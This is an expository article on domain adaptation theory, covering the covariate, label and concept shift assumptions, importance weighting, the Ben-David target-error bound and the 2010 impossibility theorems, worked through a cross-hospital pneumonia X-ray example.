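# The no-free-lunch argument for domain adaptation, and why its assumptions cannot be verified without target labels

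## Learning in one setting and predicting in another

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with training a model in one setting, the source, and using it in another, the target. The source supplies examples with known answers, and the target is where people will rely on the model's predictions. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) places domain adaptation within the wider field of transfer learning, as the case where the task stays the same while the distribution of the data changes. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on a person's work mailbox and then used on their home computer. The task is still to catch spam, but the filter may mistake personal emails for spam because the mail is different.

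In the example used from here on, Hospital S has several years of chest X-rays, each with a record of whether the patient had pneumonia, and its engineers train a model to predict pneumonia from the image. Hospital T, in another city, wants to use the model. T can export as many X-rays as needed, but nobody there has checked which patients had the disease. The input x is the image, and the label y is whether the patient had pneumonia. The learner has a labelled sample of pairs (x, y) from S and an unlabelled sample of x from T. Learning a predictor for T from these two samples is called unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). Without target labels, the learner cannot directly count the model's mistakes at T.

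*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a similar pneumonia model, but the setting changes over time instead of between cities. In the training data, assembled in August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the same model flags 5% of the week's patients. The model is fixed, so the images must have changed. No one can tell from the images alone whether the model is still accurate, or whether the true rate is 5% or something higher. Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution of images and diagnoses changes.

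### Three kinds of shift

That joint distribution, p(x, y), factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the input distribution, p(y|x) the probability of each label given the input, p(y) the frequency of each label, and p(x|y) the distribution of inputs within each class. The usual assumptions keep one factor the same across the two settings and let the other change.

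- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. T treats older patients, so its X-rays look different on the whole, but any given image carries the same chance of pneumonia in both hospitals.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. T's X-rays date from a winter outbreak, so more patients are ill, but pneumonia looks on film as it always did.
- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) itself changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy opacities that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

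Covariate shift and label shift are competing assumptions, and a learner who picks the wrong one will make the wrong correction. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient a 7.5% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the rate to 10%, that chance rises to 47%. The cough rates within each group are unchanged, so label shift holds, but p(y|x) has changed, so covariate shift fails. Strictly speaking, then, label shift changes p(y|x) too, but it is more tractable than concept shift in general because the whole change follows from a few numbers, the class frequencies.

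Papers define covariate shift and concept shift inconsistently. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes to call any change in p(x) covariate shift, whether or not p(y|x) stays fixed. The 2024 survey of medical imaging uses a narrower definition for concept shift and, where the inputs cause the labels, applies the term only when p(x) stays fixed. Here covariate shift always includes a fixed p(y|x), because the assumption is useful only because of that condition.

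Which assumption is plausible depends on how the labels were produced. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A dermatologist's visual grade of a skin lesion would have changed, so the image causes the label, and a change of population then looks like covariate shift. When the label is a biopsy result, which editing the image would not affect, the disease causes the image, and a change in how common the disease is looks like label shift. Labels that engineers extract from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

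In practice, moving a model between hospitals can also involve several changes at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on mostly young patients scanned with a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. The population and the image quality change together, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. Treatment policy can differ as well. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* considers a model trained on data from a Boston hospital to predict deterioration in cardiac patients. A hospital that intervenes earlier may see fewer deteriorations among patients in the same physiological state, which is concept shift even though the label's definition is the same.

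### Importance weighting

Covariate shift, where it holds, gives the learner something to work with at once. The standard method is importance weighting, which counts each source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target. For a predictor h and any measure of loss,

E_T[loss(h(x), y)] = E_S[w(x) · loss(h(x), y)], with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where E_T and E_S are averages over target and source. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the method to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000 and give the derivation. The source average weights each case by p_S(x) p(y|x). Multiplying by w(x) cancels p_S(x) and puts p_T(x) in its place. Because p(y|x) is the same in both settings, the product p_T(x) p(y|x) is exactly the target's joint distribution.

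Suppose 20% of patients at S are over 70, compared with 60% at T, and the model misdiagnoses 10% of the over-70s and 2% of the rest. Its error at S is 3.6%. The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the older patients and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the younger ones, so the weighted source error is 0.2 × 3 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% = 6.8%. This equals the true error at T. The calculation uses no labels from T, but it relies on the assumption that the model errs equally often on a 75-year-old in either hospital, which covariate shift guarantees if age is the model's only input.

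The source must also cover the target. If T treats children and S never did, p_S(x) is zero for them and no weight exists. Castro and colleagues say that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data. Where the source covers the target only thinly, the weights become very large and a handful of source patients dominate the average. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs have density −log(x), and the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0.

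One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the shift and 1 corrects for it in full. Lower powers give steadier estimates with more bias. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the learner does not know, such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the labels. Liu and colleagues instead compare the target with a mixture of source and target, which keeps the ratio bounded, then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. Their method needs only unlabelled inputs from both settings to estimate the weights, but their guarantee for the resulting predictor assumes covariate shift.

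Label shift can also be corrected by reweighting, with one weight per class, p_T(y) / p_S(y). The learner cannot observe p_T(y) directly, so Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's predictions at T and the rates at which the model predicts each class for a given true class at S. Under label shift, these rates are the same at T.

### The classical no-free-lunch theorem

All these corrections depend on an assumption, and an older result shows why learning from examples needs one. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their off-training-set error, which is their error on inputs that do not appear in the training data. He proved that for any two algorithms A and B, there are, in a precise sense, as many possible true labellings under which A does better as there are under which B does. Averaged over all labellings,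 every algorithm does equally well on unseen inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is described by three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible bowls, and the learner must predict which are tasty. The training data include the labels for six bowls, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, its error on the two bowls is one half, however it uses the training data.

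The theorem applies even to common-sense methods such as cross-validation, which holds back part of the data and keeps whichever candidate algorithm predicts that part best. Wolpert showed that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst candidate, does as well on average over all labellings. The result holds when the score is a count of errors, but under squared error, as Wolpert also noted, some algorithms have an advantage before any data are available.

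How much this matters depends on how seriously one takes the average over all labellings, which treats a world of pure noise as no less likely than one with regularities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that using a uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the uniform average as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and does not defend it as a belief. He concludes that an algorithm succeeds to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to, and that the case for that fit has to come from outside the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule leading from data alone to predictions carries some bias, but point out that many standard methods take their bias as an explicit input, in the form of a hypothesis class H, the set of predictors the learner may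 choose from. One can then justify such a method relative to H by showing that it finds a predictor nearly as good as the best in H.

Ordinary learning theory provides justifications of that sort for error over the whole input distribution if training and test cases come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation drops that condition but gives the learner the target inputs, which the classical setup does not. These inputs show which patients T treats, and therefore where accuracy matters, and under covariate shift they determine the weights. But they cannot lower the learner's error in Wolpert's average. In the oatmeal case, the learner already knows exactly which two bowls remain, and its average error is still one half. Target inputs can help only if some assumption connects them to labels, and impossibility theorems from 2010 show that some natural assumptions of this kind are not enough.

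### A bound on target error

What theory can offer is a guarantee with a condition attached. The best-known one dates from 2006, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, bounded a model's target error on the assumption that source and target share one labelling rule. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and gave the bound its usual form. For every predictor h in H,

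target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + lambda

The source error is the share of patients at S whom h misdiagnoses. Labelled data from S suffice to estimate it.

The second term contains the input distance d. Take any two predictors in H and consider the patients on whom they disagree. Such patients may be more common in one hospital than in the other, and d is twice the largest gap in frequency that any pair of predictors produces:

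d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

The distance d runs from 0 to 2. Ben-David and colleagues chose it over the more familiar total variation distance, which measures the largest gap over every possible set of inputs. Total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, but d can, provided H is not too rich. The estimate comes from training a classifier to tell X-rays from S, marked 0, apart from X-rays from T, marked 1. The better the best classifier does, the larger the distance. (For d exactly, the classifiers have to be the disagreement patterns between members of H.) With finite samples the bound gains a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows. Finding the best separating classifier is intractable even for linear models, so practitioners settle for a good one, which can understate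 the distance.

The joint error, lambda, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single member of H achieves. It is small when some model in H predicts accurately at both hospitals, even if nobody knows which one.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the predictor that achieves lambda.

1. At T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
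2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement at T exceeds their rate at S by at most d/2.
3. At S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up leaves the source error of h, d/2, and the two errors of h*, which together make lambda.

| Term | What it captures | Data needed | Measurable without target labels? |
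|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | How often the model is wrong at S | Labelled images from S | Yes |
| d/2 | How differently S and T distribute the inputs, as far as H can tell | Unlabelled images from S and T | Yes |
| lambda | Whether any one model in H suits both hospitals | Labelled images from S and T | No |

Suppose the source error is 4% and d is 0.2. If lambda is 3%, the model errs on at most 17% of T's patients. If lambda is 50%, the bound is 64%, which gives no useful assurance for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The two cases can be impossible to tell apart using only labelled data from S and unlabelled images from T.

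Ben-David and colleagues write that estimating lambda requires estimating the target error of h* independently of the source data, and that anyone with enough labelled target data to do so would not need to adapt a source model. In their lecture slides, *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) likewise note that one can estimate the distance from unlabelled data but needs labelled data to estimate lambda. The same difficulty arises with other ways of measuring distance. Redko and colleagues tabulate about two dozen sets of later and related results, and mark most of them as containing a term that the learner cannot estimate.

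Covariate shift does not make lambda small either. Even when both hospitals share a labelling rule, some member of H can agree with it on nearly all of S's patients while no member does so on T's. Ben-David and colleagues pointed this out in 2006 but set it aside, reasoning that such cases do not arise in realistic problems when H is rich enough. That is probably a fair judgement for many of the language tasks they had in mind, since what counts as a noun is the same in financial news and medical abstracts, but somebody has to make it again for a new hospital. In the same paper, they proposed choosing a representation of the inputs, the features the model uses, to make source error and distance small together. But changing the features also changes which predictors are available, and therefore changes lambda by an amount that cannot be determined from the unlabelled images.

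## Proofs that no adaptation method can always succeed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labels from T, no method can be relied on to do well when d or lambda is large, even if covariate shift holds. This includes methods that study T's images before settling on a model. The bound alone left open whether such methods could succeed. It applies to every predictor in H, including one trained at S without any images from T, so d and lambda might appear in it only because it covers such naive training. In a talk that year, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010), Ben-David also asked whether unlabelled target samples can reduce the error at the target, or whether one can do no better than train at the source and analyse the result.

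In the paper, Ben-David and colleagues list three requirements for a good assumption about source and target. A domain expert should be able to judge fairly reliably whether it holds for the task at hand, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should lead to a guarantee, which is the only requirement their theorems address. They thought that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three.

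### When an assumption suffices

A learner, in the paper's sense, is any procedure that takes m labelled cases from S and n unlabelled cases from T and returns a predictor, which need not belong to H. It succeeds on a pair of hospitals, with accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, if

Pr[ target error of its output ≤ lowest target error in H + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the two samples. The comparison with the best member of H means that nobody blames the learner for an H that contains nothing good.

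A condition on the pair of hospitals suffices for adaptation if there is one learner such that, for every ε and δ, some sample sizes m and n let it succeed on every pair that meets the condition. When the condition is that a quantity such as d or lambda is small, how small it must be can also depend on ε and δ.

These clauses introduce the learner first, then the accuracy, then the sample sizes, and the hospitals last. Because of this order, an engineer who knew only that the condition held could look up how much data to collect and rely on the learner at any hospital that met the condition. It would not be enough for each hospital to have some method that works there, because the engineer could not tell which method that was.

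### Six points from each hospital

Example 6, the paper's simplest construction, shows how little covariate shift may contribute. Suppose software reduces each X-ray to a score x between 0 and 1, and H contains only cut-off rules. The rule h_t, with cut-off t, predicts pneumonia (1) when x is below t and no pneumonia (0) otherwise. Patients' scores are multiples of 2/23. T's patients are spread evenly over the six even multiples and all have pneumonia, while S's patients are spread evenly over the six odd multiples and none has it.

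| Score, as a multiple of 2/23 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Covariate shift holds trivially, because no score occurs in both hospitals.

The input distance d is small. Two cut-off rules disagree on exactly those patients whose scores lie between the two cut-offs. Because the points alternate between hospitals, any such range of scores contains either equally many points from each hospital or one extra point from one of them. The largest gap in probability between the hospitals is therefore 1/6, and d is twice that gap, or 1/3.

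The joint error lambda is large, at 5/6. A cut-off just above 0 classifies all of S's patients correctly but only one of T's six points, so its errors at S and T add up to 5/6. Raising the cut-off past the next two points corrects one mistake at T and introduces one at S. No cut-off brings the sum below 5/6.

A learner that minimises its error at S may well choose the cut-off 0, which classifies everyone as healthy. This cut-off has a source error of 0, so the bound from the previous section on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. Its actual target error is also 1, so the bound is exact here.

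The paper gives different values, ξ for d and 1 − ξ for lambda, where ξ is the spacing between neighbouring points, and Redko and colleagues repeat them in their survey. With a spacing of 2/23, these are about 0.09 and 0.91. They are approximations with the correct limits. With N points per hospital, the exact values are 2/N and 1 − 1/N, and the bound for the cut-off 0 is 1 for every N. At a thousand points each, d is 0.002 and lambda is 0.999. The two hospitals then look almost identical to anyone comparing their scores using cut-offs, but a model that makes no errors at S can misdiagnose every patient at T.

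### Importance weighting with the same data and opposite results

The next two examples test a learner that uses T's scores, since one that ignores them cannot adapt to them. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) proposed weighting the source sample to make its input distance from the target sample as small as possible, then running an ordinary learning algorithm on the weighted sample. Where S covers T, as it does in both examples, these weights approach the ratio p_T(x) / p_S(x) as the samples grow.

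In Example 7, S's scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Its patients have pneumonia unless their score lies between 0.7 and 0.9. T's scores are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and all of its patients have pneumonia, just like the patients at S with such scores. Covariate shift holds. (The region above 0.9 has a width of 0.1, which is a free parameter in the paper.)

Without weights, the best cut-off at S is 0.7. It misses the 10% of S's patients who score above 0.9, but a cut-off of 1 would wrongly flag the 20% who score between 0.7 and 0.9. At T, where everyone scores above 0.9, the cut-off of 0.7 misses every case. Weighting gives S's patients above 0.9 a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0. This moves the best cut-off to 1, which classifies every patient at T correctly.

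Example 8 leaves S as it is, along with T's scores, and changes only T's diagnoses. Now nobody at T has pneumonia.

| | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia at T | all | none |
| d | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| lambda | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target error without weighting (cut-off 0.7) | 1 | 0 |
| Target error with weighting (cut-off 1) | 0 | 1 |

The labelled scores from S and the unlabelled scores from T come from the same distributions in both examples. Any procedure that uses only these data to decide whether to apply the weights will tend to make the same decision in both, and that decision is disastrous in one of them. Knowing d and lambda does not help either, because the distance d is identical in both examples (the paper gives 0.9, which leaves out the factor of 2 in its definition) and lambda is slightly more favourable in the example where weighting fails.

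Applying the bound again, with the weighted source in place of the original one, explains the reversal. Weighting lowers d from 1.8 to 0 in both examples. In Example 7 it also lowers lambda, from 0.2 to 0. In Example 8 it raises lambda from 0.1 to 1, because the weighted source patients have the same scores as T's patients but the opposite diagnoses, so the error rates of any cut-off at the two hospitals add up to 1. The engineer can measure the drop in d but has no way to measure the rise in lambda.

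Example 8 breaks covariate shift, since a patient who scores 0.95 is ill at S and healthy at T, so a defender of importance weighting can fairly object that nobody recommends these weights for such a case. Ben-David and colleagues answer this objection by combining the example with the alternating points of Example 6. Above 0.9, they place S's patients on the odd points of a fine grid and T's patients on the even points. S's patients above 0.9 still make up a tenth of its total and still have pneumonia. But no score above 0.9 now occurs in both hospitals, so covariate shift holds whether T's patients are all ill or all healthy. The values of lambda do not change, d stays at about 1.8, and weighting still moves the cut-off from 0.7 to 1, which is right in one case and wrong in the other.

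After this change, the plain ratio p_T(x) / p_S(x) is no longer defined at T's scores, because S has no patients there. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of modern high-dimensional problems. Mansour and colleagues' version remains usable because it matches how often patients fall in each interval of the scale and does not need S and T to share exact scores.

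### Two labellings that the learner cannot tell apart

The general proof uses the same idea. It fixes the input distributions of both hospitals, which have no inputs in common, and the labels at S. It then compares two labellings, g1 and g0. Both agree with S's labels on all of S's inputs, but g1 assigns 1 to every input at T and g0 assigns 0. Covariate shift holds under both.

1. The learner's data are distributed identically under g1 and g0. The source sample carries S's labels, which are the same in both cases, and the target sample carries none. A given data set is therefore equally likely under either labelling, and the learner answers it with the same predictor h.
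2. For any patient at T, h predicts either 1 or 0, which is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Averaged over T's patients, the error of h under g1 and its error under g0 add up to exactly 1.
3. So every possible data set leads either to an error of at least 1/2 under g1 or to an error of more than 1/2 under g0, and never to both. This sorts all data sets into two groups.
4. The probabilities of the two groups add up to 1, so one group has a probability of at least 1/2. If it is the group that leads to failure under g1, let g1 be the truth about T. Otherwise let it be g0. Either way, with probability at least 1/2, the learner's target error is at least 1/2.

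For a yes-or-no diagnosis, an error of 1/2 is no better than a coin toss. Randomised learners do no better, since one can treat their random choices as part of the data in the third step. The task itself is solvable, because H contains a perfect rule for T under either labelling. With cut-off rules, a cut-off of 1 is perfect under g1 and a cut-off of 0 is perfect under g0. The learner therefore fails to meet the definition for any ε and δ below 1/2.

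The two theorems apply this argument to different examples. Theorem 2 applies it to the alternating points of Example 6, with enough points to make d as small as one likes, so covariate shift and a small d do not suffice. Theorem 1 applies it to the interleaved version of Examples 7 and 8, with the region at the top of the scale narrow enough to make lambda as small as one likes, so covariate shift and a small lambda do not suffice either.

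Both results apply beyond cut-off rules. Theorem 2 holds whenever the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how rich H is, is the size of the largest set of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. Theorem 1 requires that, on some set of inputs, the members of H behave like at least three cut-offs, each flagging everything the previous one flags and something more. Linear classifiers meet that requirement.

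Both theorems quantify over the two input distributions first, then the learner, then the sample sizes, and finally the labelling of T. They rule out a method that does well under both labellings. But because the labelling comes after the learner, there need not be any hospital that defeats every method. If all of T's patients are ill, for example, a program that always prints "pneumonia" makes no mistakes.

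The labelling is chosen after the sample sizes, so the one on which the learner fails could differ with the size of the archive. But there are only two candidate labellings, so as the samples grow, the learner must fail on at least one of them infinitely often. For any given learner, there is therefore a fixed hospital at which it never becomes reliable, however many source cases and target images it receives.

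The 2010 proof needs only two labellings, both of which satisfy the proposed assumptions. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, it does not average over labellings or claim anything about how probable they are. Anyone who finds one of the two far-fetched has to state a further assumption that excludes it.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) applies the same device to a learner that receives labelled examples in stages. Given any three different yes-or-no labellings of an infinite set of inputs, at each input at least two of them agree, so some pair agrees at infinitely many inputs. If those inputs arrive first, the learner's sample can stay the same under both labellings for arbitrarily long, and its single answer cannot match both. This conclusion is weaker than the 2010 result of Ben-David and colleagues, since the learner misses the exact labelling but may come very close to it. The 2010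 result gives an error of 1/2 because its two labellings disagree about every patient at T.

### Which pairs of assumptions are enough

A small d with a small lambda is enough for adaptation to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of the two is not. The values of d and lambda in the two constructions show why.

| Construction | d | lambda under g1 | lambda under g0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating points, N per hospital | 2/N | 1 − 1/N | 0 |
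| Interleaved Examples 7 and 8 | about 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the alternating points, d is small under both labellings. Also requiring a small lambda would exclude g1 and leave only g0, under which nobody at either hospital is ill and reusing the source model works. In the interleaved construction, lambda is small under both labellings, so requiring a small lambda excludes neither. Patients like T's are rare at S, so a model can be wrong about all of them and still err on only a tenth of S's patients. Low error at S is therefore compatible with either labelling of T's patients. Requiring a small d would exclude this construction, because d cannot be small when T consists entirely of patients who are rare at S.

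Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in their paper on learning from different domains which shows that a small d and a small lambda are enough. Some member of H has a source error of at most lambda, so a learner with plenty of labelled data from S will find a model that does about as well on S. By the bound, that model's target error is at most about d/2 + 2 · lambda. If d is 0.1 and lambda is 0.02, the model errs on no more than about 9% of T's patients.

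The learner in this argument never looks at T's images. The impossibility paper calls such methods conservative, meaning that they use the target sample, if at all, only to assess a model they have already trained. So in the only one of the three cases with a guarantee, the guarantee does not come from adaptation. It does not depend on the covariate shift assumption either. Ben-David and colleagues call that assumption "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and adds nothing once both hold. Redko and colleagues agree that it becomes redundant.

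Adaptation can succeed without a small d, even though the theorems' titles use the word "necessity" for both a small d and a small lambda. In Example 7, d is 1.8 out of a possible 2, and importance weighting brings the target error to 0 because S covers T and covariate shift holds. The theorems show only that, among these three assumptions, covariate shift cannot make up for the absence of either of the others. A fourth assumption might, and coverage of the target is the obvious candidate.

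Replacing lambda with a similar quantity does not help either. Mansour and colleagues measure how often the best rule for S and the best rule for T disagree about S's patients. In the interleaved construction, the rules disagree on 30% of S's patients if T's patients are all ill, because the two cut-offs are 0.7 and 1, and on none if T's patients are all healthy, because 0.7 is then best for both. The disagreement shrinks as the region at the top of the scale narrows, so assuming that it is small also fails to separate the two labellings.

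Covariate shift, the basis of many methods, contributes nothing here because it only constrains inputs that occur in both hospitals. Suppose every scanner stamps its hospital's code in the corner of the image. Then no image from T could have come from S, and covariate shift would hold whatever diagnoses T's patients had. If the engineers crop the stamp off, covariate shift becomes a real claim about medicine that may be false. The strength of the assumption therefore depends on what counts as the input.

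*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) draws a harsher conclusion from the same gap, for a learner with no information about the target. The covariate shift assumption does not constrain the labels of inputs unseen in training. If a representation of the data is useful for some target that includes unseen inputs, one can therefore build another target, equally compatible with the assumption, for which it is worse than always predicting the same label. The construction puts weight on one unseen input and gives it the label that the constant prediction would get right. There are infinitely many such targets. The learner in the 2010 theorems knows exactly which inputs T contains, but has no more information about their labels.

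### If the hospitals do share some patients

Importance weighting was already known to need a source that covers the target, and users of covariate shift often state coverage as part of the assumption. The examples in these proofs lack coverage, because T's patients have scores that no patient at S has. Ben-David and colleagues anticipated the objection that the proofs work only for this reason. They write that they left coverage out of the examples for clarity, and that one can restore it by giving "some very small weight" to every point that has none, without changing the phenomena.

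Their reply is easy to test on the alternating points. Suppose one in a million of S's patients have scores in T's half of the grid, spread evenly over it. Covariate shift now requires these patients to have the same diagnoses as T's patients with the same scores. A learner restricted to g0 and g1 can then tell which is correct from a single such patient in the source sample.

Suppose S supplies 10,000 labelled cases. There is about a 99% chance that none of them is such a patient, in which case the learner's data look the same under both labellings and the proof works as before. The learner therefore still fails with a probability of at least 49.5% under one of the two labellings. With a million cases, the chance of seeing no such patient falls to 37%. With ten million, it is below one in 20,000, and the proof no longer guarantees a substantial probability of failure.

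So the reply is only partly correct. By the paper's definition, an assumption suffices only if some sample sizes work for every pair of hospitals that meets it. Whatever sizes an engineer names, some weight is small enough to make them inadequate, so covariate shift with coverage and a small d still does not suffice, and neither does covariate shift with coverage and a small lambda. The theorems as stated are stronger, though. They fix the two hospitals first and then show that no sample size is enough. With a fixed weight on each of T's points, the constructions no longer show this, because a large enough source sample will reveal the label of each point.

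Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe a learner with unlimited samples under covariate shift. This learner knows both input distributions and the correct label of every input in the source's support, the set of inputs that can occur in the source. That determines all the target's labels if the source's support contains every target input. Otherwise, the labels of the target inputs outside it remain undetermined, however large the samples become.

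Ben-David himself later put a figure on how much coverage is worth. In lecture slides, Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, assumes that each input is at least C times as common at the source as at the target, for some C above zero. Under covariate shift, every predictor then satisfies

target error ≤ source error / C

and a learner that can make its source error as small as it likes can do the same at the target. It needs no target inputs at all, "if one ignores the issue of sample sizes", as the slides put it. In the example above C is one in a million, so a guaranteed target error of 10% would require a source error of one in ten million.

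The slides also point out that the result can become meaningless when the source error has a floor above zero. This is normal in medicine, where an X-ray does not settle every diagnosis. With a floor of 1%, the inequality would limit the target error to 10,000, which is no limit at all. With unlimited samples, a learner could still work out the more likely label of each input despite the noise, but it would have to see each input many times. The number of samples this takes depends on how many possible inputs there are. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

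Real hospitals are much closer to the case with a very small weight than to the case with unlimited samples. There are vastly more possible chest X-rays than any archive holds, and two images practically never match in every pixel. Ben-David and colleagues make this point about realistic tasks in general. When the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, and any labels in them are then consistent with covariate shift. Coverage may well hold in principle, but the engineer still learns nothing from it about the particular images at T.

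Engineers still expect a model from S to be of some use at T, and they are often right. They rely on similar images having similar diagnoses, which is not part of the covariate shift assumption. A learner that could rely on neighbouring patients sharing a diagnosis would choose correctly in both constructions. Among the alternating points, g1 flips the diagnosis from each score to the next, while g0 gives neighbours the same one. In the interleaved version of Examples 7 and 8, g0 gives neighbours different diagnoses above 0.9, while g1 gives them the same one.

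## How far stronger assumptions and average cases help

An engineer could fairly call these constructions contrived, since no real disease alternates between present and absent from one score to the next. Theorists have tried both making stronger assumptions that rule out such cases and keeping the cases but weighting each by how likely it is.

### Good coverage and a very small class

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes strong assumptions in the learner's favor. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as common at S as at T, so C is at least 1/2 and no importance weight exceeds 2. The learner also knows a class H of VC dimension 1, about as simple as a useful class can be, and knows that some member of H makes no mistakes at T.

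Ben-David's slides state the result in full. For every finite set X of possible inputs, there is a class H of this kind such that, whenever ε + δ < 1/2, no learner achieves a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every pair of hospitals meeting these conditions if

s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

Here s is the number of labelled cases from S, t is the number of unlabelled images from T, and |X| is the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, the learner needs at least 775,000 samples. A 20-by-20 grid of black or white pixels allows about 10^120 images, which raises the requirement to about 10^60 samples.

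Suppose S draws evenly from N possible patient images, half of which show pneumonia, in no discernible pattern. T draws evenly from either the half with pneumonia or the half without, so either all of its patients are ill or none are. H contains only two rules, "everyone is ill" and "nobody is ill", and one of them is perfect at T.

The learner has to find out which half T's images come from. An image that occurs both in T's archive and among S's labelled cases shows which half it is, because its label applies to all of T. Without such a match, the data are equally likely whichever half it is, provided that S's sample has as many ill patients as healthy ones and no image occurs twice. The expected number of matches is s · t / N, so with samples of equal size, a match becomes likely only when each contains roughly √N images. The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people probably includes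 two with the same birthday.

The problem is hard only because the importance weights are unknown. Someone who knew p_T(x) / p_S(x) would see a weight of 2 on about half of S's cases and 0 on the rest, and one label from a case with weight 2 would give the answer. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) places Ben-David and Urner's theorem at the extreme where the input densities are unknown.

The learner can estimate the weights if the densities have a simple enough form. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) assume that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution in each setting and that the two distributions are close. With k measurements per patient, they use on the order of k²/ε² samples to estimate the target average of any bounded function, however irregular, to within ε. If the function equals 1 where a fixed model errs and 0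 elsewhere, this average is the model's target error.

This works because a normal distribution has so few parameters that a moderate sample from T is enough to estimate its density everywhere, including at images outside the sample. The learner therefore does not need exact matches. Adil and Błasiok extend the result to other densities that a learner can estimate efficiently, as long as the ratio between the source and target densities stays bounded for most inputs. A short list of laboratory values might satisfy these conditions, but nobody has a comparably simple density for raw chest X-rays.

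### What unlabelled images and smooth labels contribute

Ben-David and Urner also proved that, in some settings, there are methods whose total sample size nearly matches the lower bound, and most of that sample can be unlabelled target images. The labelled part need only be as large as ordinary learning theory requires for H. In the example with a trillion possible images, a million labelled cases and a million unlabelled images give one expected match, and so do a thousand labelled cases and a billion unlabelled images. The subtitle of their 2014 article, *Domain Adaptation: Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?*, refers to this tradeoff.

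Surprisingly, knowing that a class contains a good rule for S helps more than knowing that it contains one for T. If H has a small VC dimension and contains a perfect rule for S, the learner can find a nearly perfect rule for S from S's labelled cases alone. When C is 1/2, that rule's error at T is at most twice its error at S. This approach fails in the example because each of the two rules misdiagnoses half of S's patients.

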